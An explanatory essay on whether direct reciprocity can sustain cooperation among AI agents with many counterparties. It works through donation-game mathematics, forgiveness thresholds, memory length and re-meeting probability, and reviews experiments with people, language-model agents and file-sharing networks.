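# Direct reciprocity with bounded memory, and what reputation adds, among AI agents with many counterparties

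## Reciprocity and the problem of many partners

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed it in 1971 to explain why self-interested individuals help one another. An individual who gives something up to help another may be helped in return later. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) write that it can explain, among other things, the exchange of favours between people, food-sharing among vampire bats, and the way sticklebacks take turns scouting near a predator. In indirect reciprocity, an agent also considers how a partner has treated others, as when a shopper avoids a seller because of other customers' complaints.

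Both kinds of reciprocity need information about past conduct, and an agent with more partners has more of it to keep. In a population of n agents, each has at most n − 1 partners, or counterparties, which are the other agents it deals with. A familiar argument holds that this limits direct reciprocity. According to the argument, once agents have too many partners to remember who did what, cheats prosper and cooperation has to depend on something else, usually reputation. The argument was developed for animals and people, and it now arises for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf and may deal with many other programs. Whether it is sound depends on what agents must remember to cooperate, which a small game makes precise.

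### A single meeting

In the donation game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by a larger amount b, while defecting changes neither. Suppose two software agents have agreed to exchange research summaries, and each must send its own file before it can open the other's. A careful summary takes effort that lowers its writer's payoff by c = 1, and it raises its reader's payoff by b = 3. A junk file changes neither payoff. If both agents send careful summaries, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2. If only one does, that agent ends with −1 and the other with 3. If both send junk files, each ends with 0.

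If the agents will never meet again, junk is the better choice whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 2 against a careful partner, and 0 instead of −1 against a careless one. Either way, the agent keeps the 1 it would have given up by being careful. Both agents therefore choose junk and earn 0, when each could have earned 2 if both had been careful. This makes the donation game a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A better memory would not help them, since they have no later meeting in which to use it.

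### Several meetings

The same two agents now meet repeatedly. A strategy is a rule for choosing an agent's move based on what has happened so far. Always-defect never cooperates. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Generous Tit-for-Tat does the same, except that after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. The table shows four pairings over four rounds, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The first agent's move and total come first.

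| Pairing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat with Tit-for-Tat | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | 8, 8 |
| Tit-for-Tat with Always-defect | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | −1, 3 |
| Two Tit-for-Tat players; the first defects by accident in round 2 | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | 7, 3 |
| Two Generous Tit-for-Tat players; same accident, and the second forgives | C, C | D, C | C, C | C, C | 9, 5 |

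Against Always-defect, Tit-for-Tat loses one unit in the first round and then stops giving. Always-defect gains 3 units in that round and nothing in the next three, while an agent that cooperates with a Tit-for-Tat partner gains 8 over the same four rounds.

In the third pairing, one accident (a corrupted file, say) sets off alternating retaliation, which lowers the pair's joint earnings from 16 to 10 and would continue for as long as they kept meeting. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) call such episodes vendettas in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, and they modelled the effect on a population of 100 players. They first allowed only four deterministic rules: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and the reverse of Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat could break into a population of defectors, but unconditional cooperators, which never get caught in a vendetta,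 then displaced it, and defectors displaced them. In the long run the population spent 61.9% of its time in universal defection. Letting players randomise helped when cooperating reduced their earnings only slightly, because it made Generous Tit-for-Tat available.

In the last pairing, one act of forgiveness restores cooperation, and the pair earns 14 in total. But the agent that slipped finishes with 9, one more than it would have earned by cooperating throughout, so an agent that could count on forgiveness would defect on purpose.

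### How much forgiveness cooperation can bear

That temptation sets an upper limit on q. Write δ for the re-meeting probability, the probability that two agents who have just interacted will interact again, and consider an agent whose partner plays Generous Tit-for-Tat. Defecting once saves the agent c immediately. The price comes at the next meeting, which happens with probability δ. Had the agent cooperated, the partner would now cooperate for certain; after a defection it does so only with probability q. The defection has therefore cut the agent's chance of receiving b by 1 − q, and the expected loss is δ(1 − q)b. Cooperating pays at least as well as defecting when

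δ(1 − q)b ≥ c, which rearranges to q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no value of q will do unless δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the probability δ that partners meet again is at least 1/3. At δ = 1/2, an agent can forgive up to one defection in three without making defection more profitable than cooperation. At δ = 0.9, it can forgive up to 17 in 27, or about 63%. Below δ = 1/3, defection is more profitable even against Tit-for-Tat, which never forgives.

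Checking one defection is enough, because Generous Tit-for-Tat responds only to its partner's latest move, so the same calculation applies to a second defection. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) gets the same threshold by comparing whole relationships. Two cooperators average b − c per round. An Always-defect player receives b in the first round and afterwards only when its partner forgives, for an average of (1 − δ + δq)b. For example, at δ = 0.9 a pair meets ten times on average, so mutual cooperators can expect a total of 20 each. At q = 17/27, a defector can expect 3 from the first meeting and 17 from the rest, which is also 20, so it neither gains nor loses by defecting.

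The condition specifies when established cooperation can withstand a defector, but not whether cooperation will become established. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated 100 players who met their partners very often (δ = 0.999) and copied one another's strategies based on average payoffs. The long-run cooperation rate was only 52% when b was three times c, and 98% when b was ten times c. The populations cycled. Strategies close to Tit-for-Tat broke up universal defection, generosity then drifted upwards because it did not lower payoffs among cooperators, and defectors returned once generosity passed the threshold.

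The condition does not include population size. If there is a limit on the number of partners, it must come from δ or from a failure in the records that Tit-for-Tat and Generous Tit-for-Tat rely on.

### Repayment by a third party

In indirect reciprocity, a third party returns the favor. Suppose agent X spends 1 unit of effort on a careful summary for agent Y, and the two never deal with each other again. By the reasoning above, X gains nothing from Y. But a third agent, Z, observed the exchange or received a report of it, so Z cooperates when it first meets X, which is worth 3 units to X. If X had sent Y junk, Z would have sent X junk. X still weighs 1 unit now against 3 later, but the later gain depends on whether accurate news of its conduct reaches Z before X does.

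Z acts on X's reputation. A reputation is an assessment of an agent, based on how it has treated others, that is available to agents that have never met it. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, a population must continually assess everyone's reputation and share the results. This takes much more machinery than Tit-for-Tat, but it does not require X and Y to meet more than once.

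### The argument for a ceiling

With these pieces in place, the argument that direct reciprocity cannot cope with many partners has four premises.

1. Selective cooperation needs a usable record of each partner.
2. Partners must meet again often enough.
3. An agent can hold, or afford, only so many records.
4. Lost or confused records let defectors profit.

Conclusion: above some number of partners, direct reciprocity fails.

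Proponents of reputation also claim that agents can lift the limit by pooling their records. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* provides the idea behind this claim by distinguishing direct reciprocity, which relies on individual memories, from indirect reciprocity, which relies on a group's collective memories.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens, 2011) treats identifying each partner and remembering the history as prerequisites for direct reciprocity, because partners are tempted to cheat a player with a faulty memory. But the record a player keeps can be very small. In the models of Schmid and colleagues, a player consults a private record before moving and updates it afterward. A Tit-for-Tat player's record contains only one move by the other player.

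The word "memory" covers two different quantities here. Memory length is the number of past rounds with one partner that an agent can take into account. Partner capacity, written m, is the number of partners an agent can keep records on at one time. Tit-for-Tat needs a memory length of only one, but an agent playing it with 500 partners still needs 500 records and some way of telling the partners apart. Premise 3 concerns partner capacity, so a proof that a short memory length suffices does not refute it.

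Premise 3 looks plausible for people. Volstorf and colleagues think the human mind cannot store every action of every partner. *Reciprocity*, a review of the behavioural and psychological research, cites laboratory work in which people trying to keep track of ten partners made errors more than 20% of the time.

The condition on q also applies to such errors if a Tit-for-Tat player treats any partner it has forgotten as a newcomer. The player then opens with cooperation, so forgetting a defection has the same effect as forgiving it. At δ = 0.9, a player that forgot more than 63% of defections would make defecting profitable, even if it meant to forgive none. Competition from other strategies can make forgetting more harmful. In the simulations of *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Tit-for-Tat lost its dominance as soon as its recall was less than perfect,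 and a form of indirect reciprocity replaced it.

Premise 4 also mentions confusion, and an agent can confuse its partners even if it remembers all of them. Crosstalk occurs when an agent's experience with one partner changes how it behaves towards another. For example, an agent that receives junk from Y might send junk to Z, who did nothing wrong. According to *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, crosstalk makes cooperation harder to maintain, requires more forgiveness, and does more damage in densely connected groups. Tit-for-Tat cannot counteract it.

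However, the argument seems to prove too much, because it implies that human reciprocity, which plainly exists, should be close to impossible. *Reciprocity* compares the 20% error rate with theoretical work in which reciprocity was unlikely to evolve even in groups of four if individuals erred 2% of the time. Early hunter-gatherer groups had more than 30 members, and people today have social networks of around 150. Either people can remember more partners than laboratory results suggest, or they use something less demanding than an exact account for each one. Volstorf and colleagues suggest one such method, in which people sort partners into cooperators and defectors, remember only the rarer type, and infer the other.

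### Why the question arises for AI agents

AI agents have begun to do business with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economic layer in which agents transact and coordinate at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments autonomously (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). An agent that delegates work in such a market faces a practical form of the donation game's problem, because the agent it hires can save effort by doing the job badly.

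The AI company Anthropic has also run two experiments on negotiation between agents. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an agent, built on the company's Claude models, that bought and sold personal belongings for them over one week. The agents found matches, haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. In the sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents bargained over books on an open trading floor. Anthropic did not design either experiment to test reciprocity. In *Project Deal*, the employees themselves met afterwards to hand over the goods, so an agent had little opportunity to cheat.

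The first market gives a sense of how thinly deals can be spread. Its 69 agents form 2,346 possible pairs. Even if each of the 186 deals had been between a different pair, more than 90% of pairs would have made no deal. The average agent took part in between five and six deals. Such an agent has few records to keep, so it could easily meet premise 3. Premise 2 might be harder to meet, because a partner met once in a week of trading may never turn up again. In a larger or longer-lived market, the share of pairs that deal and the number of deals per agent could both change, though not necessarily together.

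The human findings also do not carry over to software as they stand. A program can write each transaction to a database and read it back without error years later, which no participant in a memory experiment can do. But it still has to find the right entry when needed, spend computation on the search, and confirm that the agent making an offer is the one the entry describes.

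## Remembering more rounds with the same partner

Premise 1, that selective cooperation needs a usable record of each partner, does not specify how long the record must be. This question arises even for an agent with a single partner, but with many partners, storage can also become a constraint. An agent with 500 partners must store 40,000 moves if it keeps each partner's last 80, compared with 500 if it keeps only the last one. If cooperation needed the longer record, an agent with limited storage could keep it for fewer partners.

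### Why one round can be enough

Game theorists classify strategies by memory length, the number of past rounds a strategy uses. Always-defect has a memory length of zero, and both forms of Tit-for-Tat have a memory length of one. Some strategies with a memory length of one use the player's own last move as well as the partner's. For example, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats the player's last move after a good payoff and changes it after a poor one.

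An agent cannot use a longer memory to exploit a partner that remembers only the last round. If the partner plays Generous Tit-for-Tat, for example, its next move depends only on the agent's last move. Nothing the agent did ten rounds ago affects what it will now receive, so remembering those rounds cannot help it earn more.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove a general version of this, building on an earlier result by William Press and Freeman Dyson. If a player reacts only to its partner's last n moves, the partner always has a best reply that depends only on the partner's own last n moves. This cuts the number of replies to check from infinitely many to 16 when n = 2, and to at most 256 when n = 3. They could then work out exactly which strategies that react only to the partner's last n moves sustain full cooperation, meaning that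 the strategy never defects first and no partner can gain by defecting against it. They assumed the game goes on indefinitely, so δ is in effect 1.

For n = 1, the answer is the familiar limit on forgiveness, q ≤ 1 − c/b. With n = 2, a player can use Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, so a single corrupted file would not start a cycle of retaliation. But a partner could exploit it by defecting every other round. With b = 3 and c = 1, that partner would receive 3 every round and lose 1 every second round, averaging 2.5 per round, whereas steady cooperation earns 2.

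To remove this profit, the player must sometimes punish an isolated defection. Let x be the player's average chance of cooperating when exactly one of the partner's last two moves was a defection. The alternating partner then averages 3x − 1/2, which is no more than 2 if x is at most 5/6. In general, x can be at most 1 − c/(2b). A partner that defects in every round must not profit either, so the chance of cooperating after two defections can be at most 1 − c/b, or 2/3 in the example. In the donation game, a two-round strategy that always answers two cooperations with cooperation need only meet these two limits.

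The pattern extends to any memory length for players that simply count defections. If a partner has defected k times in the last n rounds, the player may cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b).

Each remembered defection must therefore lower the chance of cooperation by at least c/(nb). At that minimum, the partner's expected loss is b × c/(nb) = c/n in each of the n rounds the defection stays in memory. The total loss is c, exactly what the partner saved by defecting. A longer memory spreads the same minimum penalty over more rounds, and a partner can't avoid that penalty by using an even longer memory.

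### What a longer record adds

Populations may struggle to find strategies that can sustain cooperation, and longer memory seems to help. In simulations of 100 players copying successful strategies, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues found more cooperation as memory length rose from one round to three. The gain was much smaller when players could respond only to the number of defections, not their timing. Longer memory helps partly because cooperative strategies take up more of the space of possible strategies relative to those that lock in defection, so a new strategy chosen at random is more likely to land near a cooperative one.

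Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion for public-goods games, where several players contribute to a shared pot. They found that long memory helped most in small groups, where group size means the number of players in one game, not the number of partners an agent deals with separately. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) also reports that long-memory strategies promote cooperation better than short-memory ones.

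However, some of the problems simulations have found with one-round memory may come from small populations. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated players using one-round strategies in a range of games. Payoffs stayed low in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma when there were 100 players and few new strategies entering, but reached the maximum in every version when there were 1,000 players and many new strategies. In a large population, a varied mix of strategies slows the drift towards excessive forgiveness that lets defectors return.

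In Nowak's simulations, remembering a second round still made a difference in the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. It also made a difference when players were restricted to nearly deterministic rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players with such rules did badly if they remembered one round but reached the maximum payoff if they remembered two. A second remembered round can thus partly replace the random forgiveness in Generous Tit-for-Tat.

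A player can sometimes use a long history without storing every round. A player that counts defections over the last ten rounds must keep all ten moves in order, so that it knows which one to drop when the next arrives. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strategy that avoids this by keeping a running tally, over the whole relationship, of how consistent the two players' actions have been. It cooperates once the tally passes a threshold. In the paper's simulations, it outperformed a range of one-round and two-round strategies. An agent could therefore take account of a long relationship while storing only a short record of it.

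### Remembering payoffs

Players in these models also need memory to decide whether to change strategy, because they copy strategies that have earned high payoffs. Payoff memory is the set of past payoffs a player considers in this decision. Standard models assume that it is perfect. A player may remember only one round when choosing a move, yet it compares average payoffs across every round with every partner, which means 99 partners in a population of 100.

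The earlier study by Glynatsi and colleagues that derived the limit on forgiveness also tested what happens when players compare only their most recent payoffs. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and there is one defector among players of Generous Tit-for-Tat who meet very often. A cooperator's last payoff is 2. The defector's is 3 if its partner forgave it in that round, and 0 otherwise. Cooperators tend to copy the defector if it was forgiven, and the defector tends to copy them if it was not. Cooperation is therefore stable only if the defector is forgiven less than half the time, which requires q < 1/2. Raising b makes no difference, because a forgiven defector still earns more than a cooperator, and the size of its lead doesn't matter. With δ below 1, the condition becomes q < 1 − 1/(2δ).

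As a result, the long-run cooperation rate fell from 52% to 37% when b was three times c, and from 98% to 51% when b was ten times c.

Remembering a second payoff restores most of the cooperation lost when players remember only one. A defector that was lucky once in two rounds averages 1.5, which is less than a cooperator's 2, so it must be lucky in both rounds to look successful. That happens with probability q², which is below one half as long as q is below about 0.71. This argument holds only if b is more than twice c. In the simulations, players who remembered two or more recent payoffs cooperated almost as much as players with perfect payoff memory. The two payoffs could come from two rounds with one partner or from one round with each of two partners. Learning to reciprocate therefore does not require a player to keep payoff records for everyone it has met, although the model assumes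 that players can see and copy one another's strategies.

### An experiment with people

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied memory length directly in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. They put 368 students into 46 groups of eight to play 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs equivalent to a donation game in which b is twice c. The computer paired each student with another member of the group in every round, so a student met each partner about 21 times. The screen showed the last zero, one, two, three or four rounds that the pair had played together. Partners were anonymous, so students could not add to that record from their own memories.

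When students saw no history, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10%. When they saw even one round, it recovered, and it ended above 50% in every group of sessions with some history. Cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when they saw two rounds. That was significantly higher than with zero or four rounds, but not significantly higher than with one or three. The experiment is better evidence that some history matters a great deal than that two rounds is ideal.

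Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. Students were less likely to defect after a longer unbroken run of cooperation. In the fitted model, the chance of defecting after a perfect record falls from 30% with one visible round to 9% with two and less than 1% with four. But a defection in the record discouraged cooperation more than an extra act of cooperation encouraged it, and a longer record keeps each defection visible for longer. The explanation is plausible, but a model with two adjustable numbers can easily fit four cooperation rates.

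Because the computer identified partners and retrieved their records, the experiment did not test how many partners a person can remember. In this respect the students resembled software agents with a reliable database, which still have to decide how to use the records they retrieve.

### Language models with long histories

A language model can take in far more than four rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with histories of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. Two or three copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers told the agents these odds, asked them to maximise their long-run total, and had them reason in writing before each move. They ran every combination three times.

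The agents played four games. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the student experiment, multiplied by 100. In the Public Goods Game, each of three players could keep a point or put it in a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, but the player who claimed less gained 2 extra points and the player who claimed more lost 2. Claiming 5 counted as cooperation. In the Trust Game, mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points and mutual defection gave each 4, while an agent that defected against a cooperator could earn 20.

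In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time with one round of history, compared with 3% to 82%, depending on the model, with none. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives some of the results as percentages of cooperative moves.

| Model and game | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
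| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100.0 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 100.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods Game | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |

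How much cooperation fell depended heavily on the game. Only two of the seven models declined in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with six in the Trust Game. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in three games, but its cooperation collapsed in the fourth, so the same model can be susceptible in one game and not in another. The count of 18 includes some mild declines, such as Mistral-7B's in the Trust Game, from 37.8% at two rounds to 34.8% at 80.

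Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the record of past retaliation. When one agent defects and the other retaliates, both moves stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds, where they make further defection look like the established pattern. Reciprocity does not require such a harsh response. With these payoffs and a 99% chance of another round, Generous Tit-for-Tat can forgive 49% of defections without making defection profitable. Two agents that forgave this often would cooperate at least 49% of the time on average, however bad their history, whereas GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 20.6% of the time.

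### Testing the cause

A long history makes the prompt long, and models might handle long prompts badly whatever they contain. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues kept the Trust Game record at 80 rounds but left only the last two real, replacing the other 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model, Trust Game | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds alone | 78 invented rounds and 2 real |
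|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

Cooperation rose in all five models although the prompt was as long as before, so length alone cannot explain the collapse. All five also cooperated more with the invented history than with a two-round history, so a long record can support cooperation if the rounds in it are friendly. The effect faded as real rounds returned to the history. With 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout-17B's cooperation rate was back down to 11.6%. Inventing a friendly past would be a dangerous remedy, though, because an agent that believed it would keep trusting a partner that cheats.

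The researchers next counted how often the models' reasoning used terms about the future, such as "long-term" and "signal", and terms about risk and past patterns. With 80 rounds of history, terms about the future made up 50% of the terms counted in the settings where cooperation survived and 34% where it declined. This is weak evidence by itself, since the list of terms about the future included phrases like "mutual benefit" and "continue cooperat-", which an agent that had decided to cooperate would naturally use.

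They therefore tried to change the reasoning by training a small set of added weights for Mistral-7B on 1,751 written arguments from the Public Goods Game. They chose the arguments for their forward-looking style, regardless of the move they led to. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game. Cooperation also rose in the games the model had not been trained on: from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

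However, 98% of the arguments that passed an initial filter for this style ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught Mistral-7B to cooperate whatever happens rather than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces this possibility without removing it, and they cite the success in other games as evidence against simple copying of moves. A match against Always-defect would have been more informative, because a reciprocator would stop cooperating while an unconditional cooperator would continue and lose c in every round.

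Removing the written reasoning had mixed effects. When agents gave only their move, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history rose from 6.9% to 100%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's in the Traveler's Dilemma rose from 8.0% to 85.2%. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still fell from 96.8% with two rounds of history to 25.3% with 80. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the Public Goods Game fell from 53% with reasoning to zero without it. Some of the improvement also looks more like a default to cooperating than reciprocity. Without reasoning, five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma even with no history, when they could not respond to a partner's past moves.

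Another test paired two copies of the same model, one that saw two rounds and one that saw 80. With Llama-4-Scout-17B in the Trust Game, the copy with the short history cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%. When both copies had short histories, they cooperated 45% of the time. So an agent that consults only recent rounds can still do worse when its partner consults many.

### When an agent cannot single out a partner

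*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) found that even one round of history can reduce cooperation. In the study, 100 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played the Prisoner's Dilemma on a two-dimensional plane. Each agent played with everyone nearby, could move towards or away from others, and had a separate record for every agent it had met. When the agents were assigned varied personality scores, cooperation fell from 90% with no history to 26% with one round and 8% with three. Without assigned personalities, it fell less, from 96% to 83% and then 51%.

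The rules of this simulation help to explain why its results differ from those in *The Memory Curse*, where one round of history produced near-perfect cooperation. Each agent had a record for each neighbour but made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that applied to all of them. To punish one cheat without moving away, it had to defect against every cooperator nearby as well, and those neighbours then had a defection in their own records. The simulation also reversed 3% of moves at random, so agents regularly had accidental defections to retaliate against. Under these rules, a longer record gives an agent more reasons to defect but no way to defect against only the neighbours who cheated.

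### How much of a record premise 1 requires

The evidence supports a modest form of Premise 1. The students cooperated very little when they saw no history, as did most of the models that reasoned before moving. But a record of one move can be enough, and the proofs show that a partner with a longer memory cannot exploit an agent for keeping its record that short. An agent with many partners therefore does not need to keep a long history of each one. Remembering more rounds can make it easier to establish cooperation and recognise accidents, if the agent does not overreact to old defections.

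The decline in *The Memory Curse* is limited evidence against long records. The paper tested seven small or medium-sized open models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and each played only against copies of itself. None faced a persistent cheat in the main experiments, so those experiments barely tested how useful a long record is for detecting one. A developer could also store every round but show the agent only the latest few, or a tally.

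The experiment also did not test partner capacity. Each agent had one or two fixed partners throughout, and Liu and colleagues never varied that number. The collapse of GPT-OSS-20B occurred between two agents that had a complete record of their last 80 rounds and no other partners to remember.

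## How often the same two agents meet again

The agents in *The Memory Curse* kept the same partners throughout, but in a market an agent may never meet its most recent partner again. So Premise 2, that partners meet again often enough, can fail even if every agent remembers everything.

### How population size lowers the re-meeting probability

Suppose n agents in a market are paired at random, and after each interaction there is a small, constant probability that the market closes for good. Let M be the average number of interactions per agent. Because the probability of closure never changes, an agent that has already had 50 interactions can still expect about M more. Since pairing is random, it can expect about M/(n − 1) of these to be with the partner it has just met.

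The re-meeting probability δ gives another expression for the same number. One more meeting happens with probability δ, a second with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Setting the two equal gives

δ/(1 − δ) ≈ M/(n − 1), which rearranges to δ ≈ M/(M + n − 1).

Direct reciprocity needs δ ≥ c/b. Substituting for δ turns this into a limit on the number of partners:

n − 1 ≤ M(b/c − 1).

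If agents average 100 interactions each and b is three times c, the limit is 100 × 2 = 200 partners. The table shows what happens with fewer partners.

| Partners | Further meetings expected with each | δ | Most forgiveness possible (q) | Share of Tit-for-Tat players needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 17% | 75% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0% | 100% |
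| 500 | 0.2 | 0.17 | none | no share is enough |

A better memory cannot raise this limit. An agent's harshest response to a partner that defects is never to cooperate with it again. The partner then loses b − c, or 2 units, at each later meeting. With 500 partners, the pair can expect only 0.2 more meetings, so the partner loses 0.4 units on average, which is less than the 1 unit it saved by defecting. For this punishment to deter defection, the pair must expect at least c/(b − c) more meetings, which is one half in this example.

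The calculation uses the standard random-matching model, which Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, analysed exactly. In their version, two players drawn at random play one round, and with probability d the game continues and another random pair plays. The re-meeting probability is

δ = 2d/(2d + (n − 1)n(1 − d)).

The game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average and each round involves two of the n players, so M = 2/(n(1 − d)). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n(1 − d) gives δ = dM/(dM + n − 1). This differs from the approximation only by the factor d, which is about 0.9999 in the example. The exact limit is 199 partners instead of 200.

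The last column of the table follows from the payoffs that Schmid and colleagues derive for a large population containing only Tit-for-Tat and Always-defect. A Tit-for-Tat player can recover its first-round losses to defectors only through repeated dealings with other Tit-for-Tat players. Combining these payoffs with the formula for δ shows that Tit-for-Tat earns more than Always-defect only if its share of the population exceeds the number of partners divided by the limit. With 150 partners and a limit of 200, that share must be above three-quarters, so cooperation becomes fragile well before the number of partners reaches the limit.

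The limit depends on the number of partners relative to M. Agents that average 10,000 interactions instead of 100 could sustain cooperation with 20,000 partners, so software's speed may help, but only if the extra interactions are with the same partners. δ falls if a market grows by attracting newcomers while each agent does the same amount of business. Above the limit, cooperation would have to rely on information from third parties, which has a different threshold.

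### Giving most business to a few partners

Few real markets pair agents at random. Suppose an agent has 500 possible partners and expects 100 interactions, 80 of them spread evenly across ten regular partners. It expects eight more interactions with each regular partner, so δ is 8/9, or about 0.89, and it could forgive up to 62.5% of their defections. The other 490 partners share the remaining 20 interactions, so δ with each of them is only 20/510, or about 0.04, far below the 1/3 that cooperation requires. Random pairing would have put δ at 0.17 for every partner and ruled out cooperation altogether. By concentrating its interactions, the agent can cooperate safely in 80% of them.

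An agent that can choose its partners can still sustain direct reciprocity with at most 200 of them, however it divides its business, because cooperation with each partner requires at least an expected 0.5 further meetings and the agent has only 100 to distribute. But the limit now applies to the number of relationships the agent maintains rather than to the size of the market, which could be 500 agents or a million.

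### Staying and leaving

Choosing partners also makes δ depend on behaviour. If agents return to partners that cooperated and drop those that did not, a defector loses future meetings as well as future cooperation. *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018) reports an experiment in which letting people pair up by mutual consent strongly increased cooperation and allowed them to form long-lasting partnerships.

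The freedom to leave also helps defectors, who can move on before anyone retaliates. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues point out that this is easier in a large population, while a defector in a small one risks running out of partners.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) studied the two effects together in *Repeated games with partner choice*. In their model, either player can end a partnership after any round, and both then find new partners who know nothing about their past. If everyone cooperated from the first round, an agent that defected and left each time would receive b in every round, compared with b − c for everyone else. So a population cannot be stable if all its members cooperate with strangers straight away.

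A population can protect itself from cheats by making the first round of each partnership unproductive. One strategy in the model defects in the first round, cooperates from the second if its partner is still there, and leaves if the partner then defects. A cheat must therefore go through an unproductive round for every partner it exploits. With b = 3 and c = 1, this makes cheating unprofitable if partnerships that neither agent chooses to leave survive each round with a probability of at least 1/2. Tit-for-Tat needs a probability of only 1/3 when nobody can leave, so freedom to leave makes this form of cooperation harder to sustain.

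Even so, Graser and colleagues found that adding the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% in simulations of 100 players, with values of b from one to six times c and a wide range of survival probabilities. The figure depends on the range of values chosen. One reason for the increase is that cooperators stay together while defectors keep returning to the pool of unattached players, where they increasingly meet one another. The option to leave also helps cooperation get started in a population of defectors.

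### Evidence from file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks offer a test in which the software has plenty of room for records. Users download files from one another's computers, and each would benefit from downloading without uploading. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated such a network in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. In each round, every player requested a file from a randomly chosen player and received a request. When a request was granted, the downloader gained 7 points and the uploader lost 1. At the start, a third of the players granted every request, a third granted none, and a third were reciprocators, which favoured players that had given a lot relative to what they had taken. Players could switch to strategies that seemed to score better.

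When players kept private histories, recording only their own dealings, a network of 60 settled at an average of 3.7 points per round out of a possible 6, while a network of 120 fell to 0.5. These were single runs, but private histories also failed in larger populations when the researchers varied the size systematically. Even the smaller network fell short of 6 because a player might ask the same reciprocator for two files before getting a chance to return the favour. The reciprocator would then refuse because it didn't know how much the player had given to others.

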